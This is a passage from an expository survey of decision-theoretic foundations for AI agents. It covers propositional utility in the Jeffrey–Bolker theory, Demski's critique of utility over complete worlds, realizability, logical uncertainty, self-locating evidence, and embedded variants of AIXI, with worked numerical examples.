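The formula needs no list of individuals, because its sum also includes rocks and random patterns. Oesterheld expects nearly all of their probability to fall on constant utility functions, which he regards as irrelevant to any choice. They are irrelevant if the constants are all 0. But if a constant of 5 has some weight, filling the grid with patterns that increase its weight raises the total.

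The sum also depends on how each utility function is scaled. Doubling an individual's utility function doesn't change that individual's preferences, but it doubles their influence on the sum. Oesterheld sets this problem aside. The sum may be infinite, or may depend on the order of its terms. No program can compute it, in part because of the prior over utility functions. Oesterheld also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that P(structure | u) seems to require settling the dispute about what a rational choice is.

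The most important limit for this question is that someone must first translate the formula into the physics of our universe. The formula solves half of Soares's problem. It defines where the preferences are in a fully described world with no labels, whereas a simple count of diamonds needs a labelled carbon atom. But it doesn't specify how an agent would translate its own theory into a grid of cells.

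Restricting the agent to theories of the chosen kind wouldn't necessarily help. If a designer allows only worlds made of classical atoms and the agent then sees the results of quantum experiments, its best remaining theory might be that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the agent the results. A count of bonded carbon atoms in the outer world would then include none of the diamonds the agent has seen. Oesterheld's formula might work better, since it searches for goals in any pattern, including patterns in a computer's memory.

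### Giving values to propositions

The methods above all assume that the utility function applies to complete states or histories of some model. Jeffrey's theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker put on an axiomatic footing, drops this assumption. It assigns both probabilities and values to propositions, such as "there is a diamond in the vault". The value of a proposition is the average of the values of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For two propositions A and B that can't both be true,

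V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For example, the proposition "there is a stone in the vault" could be true because there is a diamond, with probability 0.45 and value 1, or because there is a glass copy, with probability 0.15 and value 0.2. The proposition's value is (0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8.

In Jeffrey's theory, if there are complete worlds with utilities U(w), the value of a proposition X is Σ P(w | X) · U(w), so any agent that values worlds also fits the theory. The induced history utility u(h) is the value of the proposition that the agent's history is h. A history and a world are both propositions in this theory, and they differ only in how detailed they are.

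Bolker's axioms go further and rule out complete worlds. Under them, any proposition that isn't impossible can be true in more than one way, however detailed it is. This suits an agent that is still learning, because it can assign a value to "there is a diamond in the vault" before it knows anything about atoms, then add finer propositions as it discovers new distinctions.

Suppose the agent learns that some diamonds are natural and others synthetic, and gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.3 and 0.15. If the value of "there is a diamond" stays at 1, the new values x and y must satisfy

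0.3x + 0.15y = 0.45.

The agent could value both kinds at 1. It could also value natural diamonds at 1.5 and synthetic ones at 0, or natural ones at 0 and synthetic ones at 3. The formula excludes inconsistent answers but doesn't determine which consistent one to use, as de Blanc's φ was meant to do. An agent may also learn something about diamonds that gives it a reason to change the value of 1. The axioms don't cover such a change because they constrain the agent's probabilities and values only at a single time.

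Decision theory can let an agent leave some preferences undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences be coherently extendible. For example, an agent may have no preference yet about synthetic diamonds, as long as it could add one without breaking the other rules. But according to a reply in the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, the standard axioms assume complete preferences, so they must be changed to allow this.

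As Steele and Stefánsson (2020) note in *Notes to Decision Theory*, preferences between propositions also don't determine a single probability function. For example, an agent might give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each and value them at 1 and −1. If we multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + V/2, where V is its value, and divide its value by the same number, heads has probability 0.75 and value 2/3, and tails has probability 0.25 and value −2. The averaging formula still holds, and as long as every original value is safely above −2, the new numbers rank all propositions in the same order as the old ones. This ambiguity affects anyone trying to infer the agent's probabilities and values from its preferences, but not a designer who specifies them directly.

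The agent's own acts are propositions too, so they get probabilities. Isaac Levi thought such probabilities made no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz argued that they are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation, according to the same notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Demski's case against utility functions on complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski uses the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to criticise a common view of utility, which he calls reductive utility. On this view, possible worlds are, more or less, complete physical configurations of the universe, a rational agent's utility function assigns a number to each of them, and a program can compute this function to any desired accuracy.

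Demski objects that this view starts from the universe when it should start from the agent. If worlds consist of quarks and the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, its utility function has to include a way to detect them in an arrangement of quarks, which is Soares's problem again. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the agent can have beliefs and values about tables as directly as about quarks, because it infers both from experience. He finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

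Ben Pace, who had held the reductive view, supported this in a review of the post. He didn't know in advance that the world would follow simple mathematical laws. He thinks he could still have acted if he had woken up in a world of wands and spells, so whatever he reasons from can't already include physics.

#### The button

Demski's argument against requiring a computable utility function uses a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, no matter when, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute this utility function from a complete record of the days. Given a record in which the agent never presses the button, the program would have to stop after reading finitely many days and output a number close to −10. But it would output the same number for a record in which the agent first presses the button on a later day, and the utility of that record is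 10.

An agent that values propositions doesn't have to read the whole record. It needs only a probability that the button will be pressed at some time, which it updates as the days pass. Say it starts by giving probability 1/2 to the button never being pressed, 1/4 to a first press on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability of a later press is 1/(2ⁿ + 1):

| Days without a press | Probability of a later press | Expected utility |
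|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent presses it immediately.

Demski acknowledges that this calculation works just as well if the agent has a utility function over complete worlds. Adding up the probabilities of all the worlds with a press gives the same numbers. So the example is a good reason not to require that U be computable, but not a reason to do without worlds.

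A critical reviewer of the post also doubts that propositions make such cases easy. Suppose that coin tosses choose a random computer program at the beginning of time, and that someone presses the button on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. The probability that the button is pressed by any given day is easy to compute. The probability that it is ever pressed equals the probability that a random program halts. This number is known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it. The agent can approximate it from below by running more and more programs, but can never tell how close the approximation is. So the value of a single proposition can be uncomputable too. The reviewer also asks whether we need uncomputable utility functions at all, when the theory of computable ones is still far from complete.

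If U has only two inputs, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed", the utility function in the button problem is just a table with two rows. The difficulty is then in choosing the probabilities that connect these two possibilities to the agent's observations, since the agent observes only whether someone presses the button on each day.

Demski's preferred version replaces the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones, before one can prove or refute them. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit with a series of bets. He admits that if delay brings some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually do so. This belief is false, but no finite amount of evidence contradicts it. He would want to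 be able to correct an agent that behaved this way, but leaves open how.

#### Does it solve the problem of reference?

The reviewer agrees with Demski that it is unnatural to define preferences on the basic parts of physics, which the agent may have to revise, but calls the Jeffrey–Bolker theory at best a hint of a solution. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how its values change with its observations, and would include a proof that such agents behave well. The reviewer also thinks it is unnecessary to give up utility functions, because infra-Bayesian physicalism offers a solution that keeps them. This theory replaces ordinary expected utility with a more cautious kind of expectation, and it has caveats, mainly a condition called the monotonicity principle.

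Pace wrote in his review that he couldn't recall why it mattered that the reductive view requires utility to be computable. In reply, Demski said he had set up a "false dichotomy" for illustration and had wanted to make three separate points: that beliefs can be about propositions without needing worlds, that the same is true of values, and that uncomputable utility functions look less strange from this point of view. He also said that most of the post's ideas were Jeffrey's from decades earlier.

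The demand for a language is harder to meet. An agent can have the proposition "there is a diamond in the vault" before it knows any physics, but it must later decide how probable that proposition is given a description of the vault in terms of quantum fields. If it learned about diamonds only from tests, such as whether a stone scratches glass, it can work out which arrangements of fields would pass those tests, but this doesn't determine whether an imitation that passes every test it knows is a diamond. Its designer could settle this by defining diamond as carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, but the agent would then have to identify carbon atoms in the fields.

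## What does the rule assume an agent can know?

Suppose an agent can find diamonds in every theory it considers. To apply the choice rule, it still has to calculate

Σ P(w | E, a) · U(w)

for each action. For this it needs a list of worlds that includes the real one, and weights that are accurate about the things it values. It has to work out what happens in each world. It also has to know what its evidence is, where in the world it is and what counts as its action. The agent model used so far grants all of this by stipulation.

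### The real world may not be on the list

If the real world has prior probability 0, no evidence can raise that probability, because conditioning only removes worlds and rescales the rest. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems of agents that are part of their own environment, uses the term "realizability" for the assumption that the true environment has positive prior probability.

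Soares points out that an agent of limited size can violate this assumption just by existing. Suppose a designer restricts AIXI's prior to programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps between observations. The agent has to run all of them to make a prediction, which takes more than t steps. With 1,000 programs and a limit of 1 million steps, for example, it may need a billion steps per prediction. A world that contains the agent has to carry out those steps too, so the prior excludes every such world and the agent gives zero probability to its own existence. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the agent's running time rises with it.

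An agent like this can still predict well. Suppose a theory h has prior weight π(h) and gives the observations e probability h(e). The agent's own probability for e is a weighted sum over its theories, so it is at least π(h) · h(e). If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the agent does worse than h by at most log(1/π(h)) in total, however long it runs. For a theory with prior weight 1/8, that is 3 bits. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI's prior doesn't commit it to assuming the world is computable, since whatever the world is like, AIXI will predict almost as well as any computable predictor.

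However, good predictions don't guarantee good beliefs. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two theories, that the probability of heads is 3/4 and that it is 1/4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of a bias towards heads by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails. For a fair coin, this difference keeps returning to zero and reaches ever larger values on both sides. The agent therefore switches forever between being almost certain that the coin favours heads and almost certain that it favours tails. Demski and Garrabrant list this kind of oscillation among the things that can go wrong without realizability, and note that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

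One repair uses credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter use them to represent ignorance about missing probability, and explain that advocates of this approach drop the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses. For example, an agent that allowed every probability of heads from 1/4 to 3/4 and judged bets by their worst case would turn down an even bet on either side of the coin.

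Another repair extends the list to worlds that contain agents like the one doing the reasoning. But if two agents each predict the other by running its program, neither ever finishes. A reflective oracle solves this. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A program could ask it "Am I more likely to output 1 than 0?" and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no with equal probability, so the program is equally likely to output 1 or 0.

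*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to build a class of strategies for players in a game. The class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who are unsure which members of the class they face. Each player can therefore give positive probability to what the others do. Game theorists call this a grain of truth, and until this line of work they knew how to get it only for small classes. A program can approximate the strategies arbitrarily closely, though nobody can tell how close it has come. The construction solves the problem of circularity, but it doesn't solve the problem of size that Soares's example raises, because it gives the players unlimited computing power.

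### Good predictors may be wrong about what matters

Worlds gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the agent's observations, but U evaluates everything in them, including what the agent never observes. One critic objected to Mennen's variant of AIXI on these grounds, while accepting that it works if the agent runs on a more powerful kind of computer than its environment does. If the environment is at least as complex as the agent, no program in the prior contains the true state of the world, so the agent applies U only to approximations. The agent favors these approximations because they predict its observations, but they needn't be accurate about anything else.

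Suppose the guard's camera covers the vault, and a second diamond is in a cellar without a camera. The guard's computer has room for two theories, which start with equal weight:

- The "lamp" theory predicts exactly how the lamp in the vault will flicker each night, but contains no thieves, so the diamond in the cellar is safe.
- The "thief" theory treats the flicker as a coin toss, but correctly gives the diamond in the cellar only a 0.4 chance of staying there.

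A theory that got both right would be too long for the computer. The guard can leave the second diamond where it is or take it to the bank, and taking it to the bank is worth 0.8. At first, the guard values leaving the diamond at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and correctly chooses the bank. Each night of flicker then doubles the odds in favour of the lamp theory. After two nights the odds are 4 to 1, so the guard values leaving the diamond at 0.88 and wrongly leaves it. After 20 nights the odds are about a million to one, and the guard still makes the wrong choice even though its predictions of the camera image are better than ever.

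The critic considered assuming that U changes little when an approximation replaces the true world. This would remove the difficulty, but the critic thought the assumption itself needed explaining. The lamp theory and a fully correct theory agree about everything the guard sees, yet leaving the diamond has utility 1 under the lamp theory and 0.4 under the correct one. Requiring theories with similar predictions to have similar utilities would rule out caring about the cellar.

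Demski and Garrabrant suggest a different approach, based on high-level models of the world that contain objects such as tables and chairs. Everything people value seems to exist in such models, and people can keep their values when their theory of physics changes. The guard could similarly use a rough theory that includes thieves to value diamonds, and a detailed theory to predict images. But information would have to pass between the two theories, which might contradict each other. Demski and Garrabrant say that standard probability theory has no good account of how models at different levels fit together.

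### Evidence may never settle what is valued

Even if the true theory is on the list, another theory may make exactly the same predictions whatever the agent does, as the rules with r and r\* did in the last section. Evidence then never changes the odds between the two theories. If their priors are 0.7 and 0.3 and both give the evidence probability x, the new odds are 0.7x to 0.3x, which is still 7 to 3.

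This does no harm if the agent values both theories' worlds equally. But suppose a ship has travelled so far that no signal from it can ever reach the agent again. On one theory the crew are alive, and on the other the ship exploded just after its last message. The agent can launch supplies that would reach the ship. Launching them lowers the agent's utility by 1, and the supplies add 2 if the crew are alive and nothing otherwise. With odds of 7 to 3 that the crew are alive, launching changes expected utility by 0.7 × 2 − 1 = 0.4. For an agent with the same utility function and the opposite odds, the change is −0.4. Even if the two agents shared all their evidence forever, neither would have a reason to adopt the other's odds.

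Under the universal prior, the odds depend on the lengths of the programs, and odds of 7 to 3 correspond to a difference of about 1.2 bits. In another programming language, the program with a living crew might be 3 bits longer while the other stayed the same. The odds would then be 7 to 24, and launching would be worth about −0.55. Changing the language makes little difference to the agent's predictions in the long run, but here it affects whether the crew get their supplies.

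A designer could restrict U to facts that might show up in the agent's observations. The prior would then stop mattering in such cases, but the agent would also stop caring about the crew once they were out of range. Alternatively, the designer could accept that the prior acts partly as a utility function. The rule uses only the products of weight and utility, so an agent with odds of 7 to 3 makes the same choice here as one with even odds that multiplies the stakes in the two theories by 7 and 3. No evidence will correct these odds, so the designer has as much reason to choose them carefully as to choose U carefully.

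### Consequences may be too hard to work out

To use a theory, the agent must know what probability the theory gives to the evidence and what happens in the parts of the world that U is about. In the agent model, this means running the program q. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the true physics and the starting state of the universe but can work out their consequences only very roughly. Standard probability theory doesn't allow such an agent, because anything that follows from what an agent is certain of must also have probability 1. They call the assumption that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs "logical omniscience".

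For example, a ticket costs 0.2 and pays 1 if a certain digit of π, too far out for any computer to calculate, is a 7. The digit is the same in every world, so under the rule the agent should buy if the digit is a 7 and decline otherwise. This is correct, but the agent can't use it because it can't find out the digit. A sensible agent would assign a probability of 1/10 to each possible digit, expect to lose 0.1 on average by buying, and decline.

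An agent could be unsure about mathematics in the way it is unsure about thieves, and condition on each theorem as it proves it. However, any prior that a program can compute is wrong about some of the mathematics from the start, because Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can assign probabilities that fit all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. Such a prior contains no correct hypothesis, and Demski and Garrabrant report that its probabilities swing wildly as the agent conditions on more theorems, much as they did with the fair coin.

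Logical induction, the method Demski prefers, only requires an agent to avoid sure losses from bets that rely on quick calculations. An agent with limited time couldn't avoid every sure loss, since anyone who has calculated a digit of π that the agent hasn't can sell it a losing bet. Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as an early attempt at a counterpart to the universal prior that also covers mathematical uncertainty.

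If an agent that values worlds gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10, it is considering ten descriptions of the world, at least nine of which are contradictory. U has to assign a number even to the contradictory ones.

The updateless theory requires even more of the agent, which must choose its whole policy in advance. With two actions and ten possible observations, it must compare 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies instead of two actions. It must also foresee every situation it might meet, whereas Demski and Garrabrant think a realistic agent must be able to come up with new possibilities as it goes along.

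### The agent may not know what its evidence is

In the agent model, the evidence E is a string of symbols that the agent reads without error. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that a person's evidence is what the person knows, and that people can't always tell what they know. For example, someone who sees a red wall in good light has the fact that the wall is red as evidence. If the wall is actually white but lit by a red lamp, the person doesn't have that evidence, because the wall isn't red, but has no reason to suspect that they lack it.

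Another of his examples is a clock with an unmarked face, which a person glimpses from too far away to read exactly. *Updating for Externalists* simplifies it to a clock with four possible positions. Suppose the glimpse rules out only the position opposite the true one. If the four positions start with equal probability, conditioning on the evidence gives:

| True position | Positions the evidence leaves open | Probability that the hand is at 12 or 6 |
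|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9, 12, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 12, 3, 6 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 3, 6, 9 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 6, 9, 12 | 2/3 |

Each position of the hand produces different evidence, so someone who could tell what their evidence was could work out exactly where the hand was. Their eyesight isn't good enough for that, so they can't always tell what their evidence is.

Good's theorem, by which free evidence never lowers expected utility, fails here. Consider a bet that wins 1 if the hand is at 12 or 6 and loses 1 otherwise. Before looking, its expected value is 0. After looking, the person accepts the bet if their probability of winning is 2/3, which happens only when the hand is at 3 or 9 and the bet loses. They decline it when the hand is at 12 or 6 and it would win. Looking therefore has an expected value of −0.5, which the person can work out beforehand. The theorem's proof requires the possible bodies of evidence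 to exclude one another and their probabilities to add up to 1. Here, each of the four has probability 3/4, so the probabilities add up to 3. Someone who noticed that their probability had risen to 2/3 could win by betting the other way, but the example rules out noticing this.

Formal models usually exclude such cases by assuming that information is partitional. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) explains that the sets of states an agent considers possible are then either identical or disjoint, and that the agent always knows what it knows and what it doesn't know. But the sets in the clock example overlap. *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets (Extended Abstract)* (2019) discusses why agents with overlapping sets act inconsistently over time, and quotes an earlier claim that almost no results justify combining such sets with the standard theory.

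One could restore the partition by conditioning on how the clock looks instead of where the hand is. Suppose the hand appears to be in its true position with probability 1/2 and in each neighbouring position with probability 1/4. If it appears to be at 12, the probability that it is at 12 or 6 is still 1/2, and looking does no harm. Interaction histories are evidence of this kind, since "diamond on screen" is the same record whether or not there is a diamond. Williamson would reply that people can also be wrong about how things look to them. A machine can similarly misread its own memory.

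Philosophers disagree about what to conclude. Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, thinks that nobody can deliberately set up an inquiry they expect to favour one answer regardless of the truth. He takes this to support the principle that an agent's evidence always includes what that evidence is. In *Elusive Externalism*, he develops a compromise in which the principle is false but a rational agent never suspects that it is an exception. Such an agent could apply the choice rule without hesitation, though it would sometimes condition on the wrong thing.

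In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow would replace the advice to look before choosing with the advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. They think looking is rational only when it is a way of doing this.

### The agent may not know where it is

A world can contain several observers with the same history. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and starts one guard if it lands heads, or two guards in separate rooms if it lands tails. All the guards have identical memories. Each can buy a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 if the coin landed tails.

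The probability of tails depends on how the guard treats its evidence. If the evidence is "a guard with these memories exists", it is true in both worlds, so conditioning on it leaves the probability at 1/2 and the ticket is worth −0.1. If the guard instead gives equal weight to each of the three guards it could be, two of whom are in the tails world, the probability is 2/3 and the ticket is worth about 0.07. The formula P(w | E, a) doesn't determine which method to use, because it treats E as something that is true or false of a whole world.

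The guards can avoid assigning probabilities to where they are by using the prior to choose a policy. If they all buy, they lose 0.6 after heads, and each of the two guards wins 0.4 after tails. A utility function that adds up the guards' winnings values this policy at 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1, so they should buy. One that averages the winnings gives −0.1, so they shouldn't. Combining policy choice with probabilities for where a guard is leads to mistakes. A guard that gives tails a probability of 2/3 and also counts both guards' winnings would pay up to 0.8 for a ticket, although the policy of buying loses on average at any price above 2/3.

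The policy approach requires the guards to care about the same things. If each guard wants only its own winnings, U(w) can't express that preference, because after tails the same world may contain a guard that wins and a guard that loses. The utility function then has to be U(w, i), where i is the observer's position.

AIXI avoids the question because each program in its prior sends percepts to a single agent. A program that describes a whole universe must therefore also specify whose percepts to send, and a position that takes 20 more bits to specify has about a millionth of the weight. Demski and Garrabrant mention a proposal that makes this explicit. The agent represents what it knows about itself by introspection separately from what the universe is like, and a "bridging hypothesis" connects the two. They aren't sure this is the right structure, and remark that it is certainly not how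 we imagine babies learning.

### The agent may not be separate from its environment

In the formula U(q, a₁…aₘ), the actions are inputs to the world from outside, so the formula can't describe Soares's Heating Up game. In this game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize with action P, or crack the box open and take all ten with action X, but finding out how to crack the box requires a very long calculation. A thermometer in the box detects heat from the agent, and the box destroys everything in it if the agent gets too hot.

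Suppose two agents both choose X. One has efficient hardware, stays cool and gets ten prizes. The other overheats and gets nothing. An environment that responds only to actions must give them the same result, because they took the same action. To score an agent in this game, we have to find it inside the world and decide what it could have done, which depends on the machine it runs on. Soares asks what it means to suppose that part of a deterministic world outputs something it doesn't.

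#### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world can fail at a trivial choice. The agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it is certain that it will take the $10, then P(world | it takes the $5) is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by the probability that it takes the $5, which is 0.

An agent that uses proofs can do worse. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

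1. Suppose S has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true. So is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.
3. The agent's logic can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if S has a proof, S is true".
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever a system of this kind proves that about a statement, it also proves the statement itself.
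5. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

More thinking time doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. One fix is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it is never certain what it will do. But a powerful predictor could recreate the problem by telling the agent its prediction.

#### A version of AIXI that predicts its own actions

Many people have assumed that AIXI would fail if it had to treat itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to prove this for a variant called joint AIXI. In AIXI's prior, programs take actions as input and predict only percepts. Joint AIXI applies a universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the same program has to predict both. Its actions therefore become evidence about the world, as in evidential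 decision theory. Conditioning on an action never requires dividing by zero, because the prior gives every finite sequence a nonzero probability.

The programs in the prior are weaker than joint AIXI, so none of them generates its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They consider an environment that repeats the agent's last action, and prove that for some sequence of actions the total probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts falls towards 0. For ordinary AIXI, this probability stays above a fixed positive number, because its prior contains the program "repeat the last action", which always predicts the percept correctly.

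Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if joint AIXI rescales its probabilities for the next symbol to add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps responding, even if an adversary picks the actions. They think this probably doesn't extend to environments with randomness, but they have no proof. Despite the negative result, they don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice, because it chooses its own actions and might never produce the bad sequence.

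They prefer a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle. Its prior includes machines as powerful as itself, so the machines it considers now include one that produces its own actions. They think its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat chances to improve itself.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on the same oracles. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that describes the agent's behaviour together with everything around it. A universe is simpler if it reuses one description for several similar agents, so the simplicity prior makes the agent expect others to resemble it. In a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, the agent cooperates because it takes its decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will too. Meulemans and colleagues regard this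 as the rational choice for an embedded agent. Causal decision theorists would defect, for the same reason that they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Which assumptions do utilities over histories need?

Defining utility over histories instead of worlds avoids some of these assumptions, but only if the goal is about the agent's record itself. An induced history utility, which averages U over the worlds that could have produced each history, still requires nearly all of the assumptions.

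| Assumption | Goal about the record, such as a sum of rewards | Induced history utility |
|---|---|---|
| The real world is among the hypotheses | Needed to choose well | Needed |
| Good predictors are right about unseen facts | Not needed | Needed |
| Evidence can settle what is valued | Not needed for theories with identical predictions | Needed |
| The agent can work out consequences | Needed for predictions | Needed for predictions and unseen facts |
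| The agent can tell what its evidence is | Needed | Needed |
| The agent knows where it is | Needed for predictions | Needed |
| The agent is separate from its environment | Needed even to state the goal | Needed even to state the goal |

A guard that values seeing a diamond in the vault does no worse by believing the lamp theory, since that theory correctly predicts what the screen shows. In general, if u lies between 0 and 1 and the agent's probability for every set of histories is within ε of the correct one, its estimate of a policy's expected utility is off by at most ε. Two theories with identical predictions give each policy the same expected utility, so their prior odds don't matter. But the induced utility of each history in which the agent launched the supplies depends on the odds of 7 to 3.

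An agent with goals about its interaction history still needs an assumption something like realizability, because the guarantee about prediction covers only the history that occurs. To choose an action, the agent has to compare that history with those that would follow from actions it may never take.

Histories also make selfish goals easier to express. Each history belongs to a particular observer, so a utility function can count "my rewards" without a separate input for the observer's position. But if two identical guards are about to see different things, each guard still needs a probability of being each one before it can predict its next observation.

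The last row of the table favours utility functions over worlds. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent may have no well-defined inputs and outputs. Without them, there is no interaction history for a utility function to rate. A function over worlds, such as one that counts the prizes an agent takes from a box or the diamonds in a vault, still has something to rate, although the agent needs some account of its options before it can use the function to choose.
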